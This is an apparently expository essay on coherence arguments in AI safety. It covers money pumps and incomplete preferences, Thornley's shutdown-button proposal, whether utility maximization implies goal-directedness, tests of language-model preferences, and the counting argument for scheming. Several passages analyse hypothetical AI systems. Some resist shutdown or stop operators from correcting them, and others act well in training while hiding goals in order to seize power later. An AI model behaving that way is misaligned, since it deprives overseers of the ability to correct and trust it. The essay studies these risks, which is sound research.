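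Consider an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, and an exploiter offers it A−, which is A minus a small payment. If it refuses, the exploiter offers B, and if it refuses that too, C. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept C at the end, because it prefers C to A. The offer of B is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so if the payment is small enough it also prefers A− to B, and it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. This agent loses money despite planning ahead, so cyclic preferences do look costly.

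Gustafsson uses four offers for the case of gaps. The table shows them adapted to the town's AI, which starts with the full library and moves down a row each time it refuses an offer.

| Node | If the AI accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library, one computer fewer | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | Library, two computers fewer | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | Pool | Go to node 4 |
| 4 | Pool without its café | Full library |

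Suppose the AI has no preference between either pool and any of the libraries. At node 4 it might choose either option. Refusing at node 3 could therefore leave it with a pool without a café, which is worse than the pool with a café, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the pool with a café. If the AI is cautious, it accepts the pool with a café. Node 2 is then a choice between that pool and a library with two fewer computers, and it might choose either. So refusing at node 1 could leave it with two fewer computers and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to a library with one fewer. It therefore accepts the library with one fewer computer, and gets nothing in return for the computer it gave up.

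The argument depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it turned down earlier. An agent that refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down violates this principle but avoids the pump. At node 4 it has turned down the pool, so it won't accept a pool without a café, and it keeps the library. At node 2 it has turned down a library with one computer fewer, so it won't accept one with two fewer. Refusing the opening offer therefore leads to either the pool or the full library, so the agent has no reason to accept it.

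Gustafsson defends separability and argues that agents who stick to earlier plans face problems of their own. This may be right as an account of rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about which agents people will build. Gustafsson doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. An engineer can build an agent that keeps a record of the options it has refused, whether or not philosophers think the record should matter to it. Other axioms are affected too. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and the one for continuity is only almost a money-pump argument.

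### Whether agents gain by filling their gaps

John Wentworth used to think that incomplete preferences were harmless, but he and David Lorell argue otherwise in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if both prefer the new one. John gives pepperoni 3 points, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, while David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any from anchovy to pepperoni.

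Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, John averages 1.5 points and David 2. If they sign a contract in advance to accept both swaps, John averages 2 and David 2.5. If offers of pepperoni are three times as common as offers of anchovy, this contract makes David worse off, but they can fix it by accepting every swap to anchovy and only a random third of the swaps to pepperoni. They then eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

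Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system has an incentive to complete its preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. The town's AI fits this description. They present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and note that, oddly, the two parties ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract.

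The gain seems to come from this mismatch. If John and David always thought ahead, they could compare whole plans before learning which pizza they would get, and both would prefer the plan of accepting both swaps, without needing a contract or a general preference for anchovy over mushroom. The argument is better when the agent is short-sighted and something else does the planning. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training algorithm could do this, and training may well fill in some gaps in an agent's preferences this way.

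Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies by planning. Under Petersen's rule, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given its current options, discards any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and picks freely among the rest. An agent that uses the rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. Such an agent with incomplete preferences is a counterexample to premise 1, because it avoids dominated strategies even though no utility function represents it. However, the rule depends on earlier options, so anyone who accepts Gustafsson's separability principle will reject it.

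### A coherence theorem with its hypotheses stated

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a result that does deserve to be called a coherence theorem. It applies to a Markov decision process without randomness, where the policy's action depends only on the time and the current state, and only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms at every step, and its utility depends only on which room it ends in. Its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the office, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could have gone to the office. The reverse must also hold, because a robot that starts in the office could have gone to the kitchen. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three are equally valuable, in which case every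 policy is optimal.

If a policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step, it can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable, and so are the final states they lead to. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only for uniform values exactly when equalities like this link all the final states.

This shows that no interesting value function fits the robot, but not that the robot loses anything by its own standards. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms could stay put every time without ever ending up in a room it liked less than one it could have reached. The robot also has no memory beyond what the state records, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that remembers which options it has refused. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof. They expect the main lesson, that coherence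 restricts agents that act now for the sake of results much later, to generalize. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligence to act this way. The theorem doesn't justify that expectation, because it assumes that the agent cares about final states.

### Whether advanced agents will avoid exploitation

No theorem supports Premise 2, that advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The usual argument for it is that developers and competition will favour competent systems, and that a competent system would not give something up for no gain.

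Competition doesn't always have this effect. Suppose one director of a company ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely and still let their boards vote, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit the cycle. Exploiting it requires knowing the board's preferences and controlling the projects on offer. It is usually easier to take advantage of a company by lying to it, and consistent preferences don't protect against that.

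Finding the option with the highest expected utility also quickly becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and developers could put the effort needed for full consistency into improving the agent in other ways. Some violations of the axioms never lead to a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a particular disaster violates continuity, but it gets a slightly lower risk in return.

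A weaker version of premise 2 still holds. Pressure to be competent probably makes agents more consistent, especially in trades they make often or with people who would exploit them. Expected utility theory could then approximate their behaviour well, though the approximation isn't very informative until someone specifies what the utility function is defined over. Since premise 1 fails and premise 2 holds only roughly, the verdict on the usual form of the coherence argument is "weakened". We need experiments to find out whether capable agents will have nearly complete and consistent preferences.

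### Tests on language models

Most of these experiments test transitivity. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on choice experiments that psychologists had designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations came from versions that Meta had trained further for chat or following instructions.

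Models are less consistent in their moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral scenarios, which varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 pairings of a model with a set. That number fell to 8 when the model had to choose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

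Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered immediately. In a separate test, a small reasoning model switched from a sure sum of money to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded that sum. These results are some evidence for the coherence argument's conclusion, since better reasoning brought behaviour closer to expected utility theory. But choices between sums of money are the easiest case, because money already puts every outcome on one scale.

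*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) constructs actual Dutch books, sets of bets that profit from a model's forecasts whatever happens. The model answered 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 stock-days. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the total stake. It was at least 0.1% on 48 of the stock-days and at least 1% on 6, while rounding alone could have produced no more than 0.005%. These losses are small, and they concern the model's beliefs, not its preferences.

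Completeness is the axiom in dispute, and it is the hardest to test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a "completeness index" as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu, so an agent with many preferential gaps could get the maximum score by always picking something. A better test would be to repeat a choice many times, improve one option slightly, and then repeat the choice many more times. A model that was indifferent between the original options should now choose the improved one almost every time, while the choices of a model with a preferential gap should stay mixed.

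Asking a model directly whether two options are comparable may not reveal gaps in its preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) described someone's preferences to two models and asked them to compare bundles that these preferences left undecided. The models almost never answered that they couldn't decide, although they got every matching comparison right when the preferences did settle it. The models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, but a model that overlooks gaps in those might also overlook gaps in its own.

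### Gaps as a design for shutdown

If nothing forces agents to have complete preferences, engineers might leave gaps in them on purpose. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed this as a way to build agents that let people switch them off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains that Thornley first proved that an agent which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it. He also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. His solution is to give the agent preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but leave gaps between futures in which it runs for different lengths. Making the longer future slightly better then doesn't give the agent a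 reason to resist shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues propose dropping continuity instead. In their design, obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. They also want assistants to allow for incomplete human preferences. When people choose between options they can't compare, they may choose differently each time, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality.

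Thornley's proposal requires the agent's preferences to stay incomplete. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that an agent which follows Petersen's rule doesn't gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was free to choose either. Petersen also proves that when unforeseen options turn up, some choices always remain arbitrary.

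A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that this initial freedom does not help with shutdown. The agent might first pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, then act as if it preferred that outcome, even stopping its operators from changing it. Avoiding dominated strategies is therefore not enough for a safe design. The agent would also have to be unwilling to give up anything to make shutdown less likely, even after it has chosen a plan.

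## Whether maximizing a utility function means being goal-directed

Suppose the coherence argument had succeeded, and we could represent every advanced agent as maximizing expected utility. That conclusion would still give us no reason to expect dangerous behaviour if it were compatible with every possible behaviour.

People worry about goal-directed behaviour, which Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For example, a robot that finds a way round every obstacle to reach the laboratory is goal-directed, while one whose arm jerks left and right according to a list of random digits is not.

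In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that both robots maximize expected utility. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, restates his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but holds that Shah missed a connection between maximizing utility and being goal-directed.

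### A utility function for any policy

The first premise has a short proof. Let π be any policy that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far, and let a history be a record of everything the agent observes and does from start to finish.

1. Let U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π would take at that point, and let U(h) = 0 otherwise.
2. An agent that follows π produces a history with U = 1 whatever chance does, so its expected utility is 1.
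3. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy has a higher expected utility, and π is optimal.

If π sometimes chooses at random, the proof still works as long as U accepts any action π might take.

Suppose the twitching robot's list begins left, right, right, left. Its utility function assigns 1 to histories in which the arm follows the list and 0 to all others, and the robot maximizes it perfectly. But the robot has no reason to resist being unplugged. Once unplugged, it takes no actions that could depart from the list, so the history still has a utility of 1. A robot whose utility increased with each twitch would have a reason to guard its power supply.

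Whether an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms depends on what counts as an outcome, which the theorem leaves open. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if the outcomes are cities and it could have stayed where it was, but if the outcomes are whole histories, it may prefer one that includes the round trip. Grace points out that people often pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home, which doesn't mean the airline has money-pumped them.

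Ngo also argues that the axioms describe an agent's preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. Behaviour extends over time, and earlier outcomes can change later preferences. Someone who has just won a million dollars may care much less about the next prize without being inconsistent. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function, although Ngo expects a very capable agent to protect its own. Calling a series of actions incoherent therefore requires a further rule for comparing choices made at different times. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence that the essay compares, but still stood by its broad argument.

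### Restricting what utility can depend on

The informal argument has to restrict the utility function to get a prediction from utility maximization. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this by letting utility depend only on the final state, which is why no interesting utility function fits the robot that always stays where it is. If we could also choose rewards for earlier steps freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. If we can put charges anywhere, we can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in empty space, away from the charges. Similarly, maximizing utility restricts what an agent does long before the results it cares about.

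Each restriction needs some support, and each excludes some sensible goals along with the strange ones.

| Restriction on utility | Reason to expect it | Strange behaviour it excludes | Sensible goal it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the final state | People often judge systems by their results | Staying put in every room while valuing the rooms differently | Playing a whole song, not just ending up believing you did |
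| Adds up the values of the states along the way | Reinforcement learning often uses rewards of this kind | Paying to travel in a circle when staying put is free | Writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years |
| Always rises with resources | Money and computing power help with many projects | Twitching according to a list | Writing one good program and then stopping |

The book example is Ngo's, and Ngo credits the song example to Shah. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether somebody has read the book every year, since records can disappear or be false. Ngo thinks people who follow moral rules also care about histories, because how an outcome came about matters to them.

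Restricting utility to states rules out few policies if the states record the past. Suppose the delivery robot goes to the laboratory when it enters the building by the front door, and to the kitchen when it enters by the side door. If the final state is just a room, this policy is optimal only if the two rooms are equally valuable. But if the robot keeps a log of which door it used, "laboratory by the front door" and "laboratory by the side door" are different final states, and an observer can assign them values that make the policy optimal. Real agents always keep something like a log. Ngo's traveller returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. People usually ignore such details when judging whether someone is inconsistent, but the axioms don't require an agent to ignore them.

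One repair is to treat two histories as the same outcome whenever no developer would care about the difference and no training process would reward it. Nobody is likely to care whether the arm jerks left and then right or right and then left, so no utility function over these coarser outcomes favours the robot's particular list of movements. This restriction seems the most promising, because training can only reward differences that it measures. But its support comes from facts about developers and training, not from a coherence theorem.

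The restriction to resources assumes most of what people want to prove. If an agent can always get more utility by using more resources, and loses nothing by taking them, then its optimal policy takes them. Whether developers will build such agents is a separate question. A contribution to *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* predicts that many developers, including AI labs, will prefer agents with narrower aims because they don't want a malfunctioning agent to destroy their digital resources. An agent of roughly human ability could care only about the quality of its code and perform just as well as one with broader aims. The contribution also predicts that these reasons will weaken as systems approach superintelligence and people give them broader tasks.

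The verdict on the step from maximizing utility to being goal-directed is therefore "relocated", because the step depends on what the agent's utility is about, which depends on how people train it. Training that scores agents on distant results may well make them care about outcomes, but the reason for expecting this is the training, not the coherence theorems.

### Grace's argument from pressure

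Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks people often read too much into Shah's argument. Coherence can affect what we should expect from AI just by making some behaviour more likely. Inventing a utility function for an agent also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs.

Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. Some utility function favours exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace describes three sources of pressure to change: the agent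 may correct itself, its designers or a selection process may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it.

Grace then suggests that correction usually leaves an agent wanting much the same things but wasting less effort. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of colours. Because its choices no longer undo each other, it pushes the world further towards what it wants, and so becomes more goal-directed.

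This is a causal claim about what happens to agents that already have preferences. No theorem implies it, and the three-line proof doesn't refute it. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts, the research group whose blog carried Grace's essay, also separates what coherence logically requires from whether agents tend to become more coherent.

It is difficult to say what an agent's actual preferences are if they aren't just patterns in its behaviour. Grace tentatively suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An agent with preferences in this sense is already somewhat goal-directed. So the pressure might make a weakly goal-directed agent more goal-directed, but it gives no reason to expect the twitching robot to acquire goals. Grace also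 admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is; humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

Researchers could test the claim by training two groups of agents on the same tasks, but letting inconsistent choices reduce reward in only one group's environment. If Grace is right, that group should become more goal-directed, even in new situations where nobody is exploiting inconsistency. If the agents only learn to refuse the particular trades that reduced their reward, the claim loses support. Comparing the groups would require a measure of goal-directedness.

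### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. They take a utility function U and consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. For each level, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill and have no other habits. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best of them predicts the real agent than random guessing does:

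MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, π′ ranges over the policies just described, and the sum is over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is the information the agent has when it makes decision D, |D| is the number of options at that decision, and E_π is the average over what the real agent does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while a mouse that always goes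 left scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it over a cliff. MEG fell towards 0 as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when their algorithm could search for the utility function that best explained the agent's moves, MEG stayed high even with a large goal area. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

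Shah's problem returns if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. The twitching robot gets the maximum score with respect to its arm movements, but 0 with respect to a ball across the room that it can't affect. Because a language model's actions are the text it produces, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed it is with respect to that text. Researchers have to choose which variables to test, and a low score may only mean that they missed the one the agent cares about. Scores also depend on where the agent spends its time, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early move that takes them to different places.

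*Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* (2024) proposes a different measure: how likely a policy is to be chosen for a randomly picked reward function. If the policy has to be optimal, the robot that stays put in all three rooms should almost never be chosen, because three random rewards are almost never equal. This measure also depends on a choice of variables, since someone has to decide what the random rewards are assigned to.

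*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes both MEG and attempts to find goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. The measures do depend on the observer's choices, but they can still be useful. Once researchers have chosen a variable, they can investigate empirically whether Grace's two groups of agents differ on it.

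### Consistent preferences in language models

The best-known evidence that current systems have something like utility functions comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options reversed and combined the answers.

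They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The more capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, whereas answering by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%.

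This result isn't empty in the way Shah describes, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. The models could have given cyclic answers, and the largest ones almost never did. But the result rules out only inconsistent answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that value systems have emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* links the findings to "goal-directed decision-making", a step that needs separate evidence.

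Critics have questioned whether such answers reflect stable preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses forced choices to study models' taste in films, cites research in which models' answers changed with the format and wording of a question and the order of the options. Combining answers from both orders removes some of the order bias but can also hide it. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent when it may have ignored the outcomes. Forced choices also can't reveal a preferential gap, so the models' growing decisiveness is weak evidence of completeness.

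Another criticism is that the models only stated what they would prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices between real-world tasks, and argues that a revealed preference requires an actual choice that the model could plausibly think it was facing. It still finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences, which suggests the trend isn't just a product of the original questionnaire. But it also cites other work on revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

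Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect anything else a model does. They repeated the questionnaire with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. For each model, they compared work done for an outcome it ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for.

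The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could notice. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than mentioning no sponsor, so the models didn't ignore the consequences completely.

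These results count against treating a consistent ranking as a set of goals that drives everything a model does, but they don't show that the ranking never matters. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Developers also train models to do good work for whoever asks, which could hide the effect of a preference on the quality of an essay. And a model may not believe that a sponsor in a prompt will actually pay. An experiment in which the model's own actions bring about the outcome, but make it do somewhat worse at its assigned task, would be a much better test of whether it pursues its stated preferences.

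## What to count in the counting argument for scheming

According to the counting argument, if future AIs have goals, they will probably scheme, because most of the goals that fit the training data would lead them to. To check an argument like this, we have to specify which set we are counting and how much weight each member gets.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its results. To earn a high reward without scheming, the model has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness. Whichever it wants, it collects the coins now in order to gain power later. The "strict" counting argument then goes as follows:

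1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 assumes that scheming works, meaning that good behaviour in training protects the model's goals and eventually gives it power.

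Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because the step from 3 to 4 treats every model as equally likely. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it. The argument can also underestimate how selective training is. Factories build working cars even though most arrangements of car parts wouldn't work. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

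Carlsmith does give weight to the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training wouldn't produce one. The number of goals still matters here. For example, Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since so few goals lead to it. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and would like somebody to break it into parts that people can analyse separately.

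### The parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training data but badly on new data. A network that does well on new data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

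One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so roughly 10^430,100,828 functions assign an answer to every pair. Roughly 10^430,096,561 of these get all the training sums right. The proportion of those that also get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks do generalize to them. By the same argument, larger networks should do worse because they can represent more functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

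Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Their parameters were usually close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

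Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason. There also seem to be lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training, and many researchers once expected large networks to overfit.

### The principle of indifference

Both arguments go from "there are more networks of this kind" to "a network of this kind is likely". This step uses the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them.

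Belrose and Pope reject this principle. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice that land on each face equally often. If we gave equal probability to every orientation of a die, we would expect it to come to rest tilted on a corner or an edge. If we divided the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle would give every event a probability of 50%.

A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, applies Bertrand's paradox to goals. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

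- If we choose both endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options equally. "A random chord" therefore has no definite probability of being long until someone specifies which method to use, and "a random goal" has the same problem.

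A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities. The post's author answers that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works. This seems right, because a count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the training process, but they should give it little weight once they learn something about it.

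### Whether a model has goals to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it only to variables that explain the others. If goals explain behaviour, we could give equal weights to goals but not to behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer work.

Belrose and Pope reject "goal realism", the view that goals explain behaviour in this way. On this view, a model might have a goal slot whose contents we could replace, and the rest of the model would pursue the new goal just as well. They expect training to avoid this design because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its actual task. They favour goal reductionism, on which a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a goal is just a compact description of the resulting behaviour.

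They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. Suppose a hospital program uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, then chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the program would more likely exploit the classifier's mistakes, for instance by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

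This is a good reason not to treat every internal score as a goal. But Carlsmith explicitly assumes a system that makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, which the hospital program doesn't have. Such planning doesn't require the goal to be stored in one distinct place. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith points out that people buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and that this goal explains the purchase even if the brain doesn't store it neatly. Doubts about inner goals therefore make the argument less likely to apply to a given model, but they don't refute it for models that do plan.

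Belrose and Pope also argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, whatever their "true" goals are. That would be enough if training covered those situations. Scheming is a worry because an opportunity to seize power may not resemble anything in training.

### Four rules that fit the same data

Suppose a network sorts parcels using three yes-or-no facts: whether a parcel is fragile, whether it is heavy, and whether it is going abroad. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of parcel. A rule determines whether a person should carry each kind by hand, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. These rules are the Boolean functions on three bits.

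The intended rule is to hand-carry fragile parcels. The training data cover six of the eight kinds of parcel, leaving out those that are fragile, heavy and going abroad and those that are sturdy, light and staying in the country. The network could learn to hand-carry each missing kind or not, so four rules fit the data.

If the four rules have equal weights, the intended one has probability 1/4. Now suppose a rule's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a rule of length L has weight 2⁻ᴸ.

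| Which parcels to hand-carry | Length in bits | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile ones (the intended rule) | 5 | 32/37 |
| Fragile ones, unless they are also heavy and going abroad | 9 | 2/37 |
| Fragile ones, and any that are sturdy, light and staying in the country | 9 | 2/37 |
| As intended, but with both of these changes | 10 | 1/37 |

The intended rule now has a probability of 86%. But the lengths depend on the language used to describe the rules. If a language had a short word for "fragile, but not both heavy and going abroad", the second rule might take 5 bits and the intended rule 9, which would give the intended rule a probability of 2/37, or about 5%. Its probability has gone from 25% to 86% to 5%, though neither the data nor the four rules that fit them have changed.

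### Replies to the overfitting parallel

Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied to Belrose and Pope that a sound counting argument counts algorithms, not functions. In the parcel example, suppose we write every rule as a program exactly 10 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the end of the rule. The intended rule takes 5 bits, and the other 5 can have any value, so it has 32 versions. Each 9-bit rule has 2 versions and the 10-bit rule has 1. If all 37 programs are equally likely, the intended rule has a probability of 32/37.

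Weighting all programs equally therefore gives the same result as halving a function's weight for each extra bit needed to specify it. A count over programs predicts that networks generalize, so the failure of the count over functions doesn't refute it. Programs that behave differently outside training also need extra bits to recognize when training is over, which makes them rarer.

Belrose responded that neural networks are very unlike the idealized computers in such arguments, and that nobody had shown that most programs or parameter settings scheme. Hubinger was willing to count a network's actual parameter settings instead, but thought researchers didn't understand them well enough to do it. So this reply supports counting as a method but doesn't show how many of the settings produce schemers.

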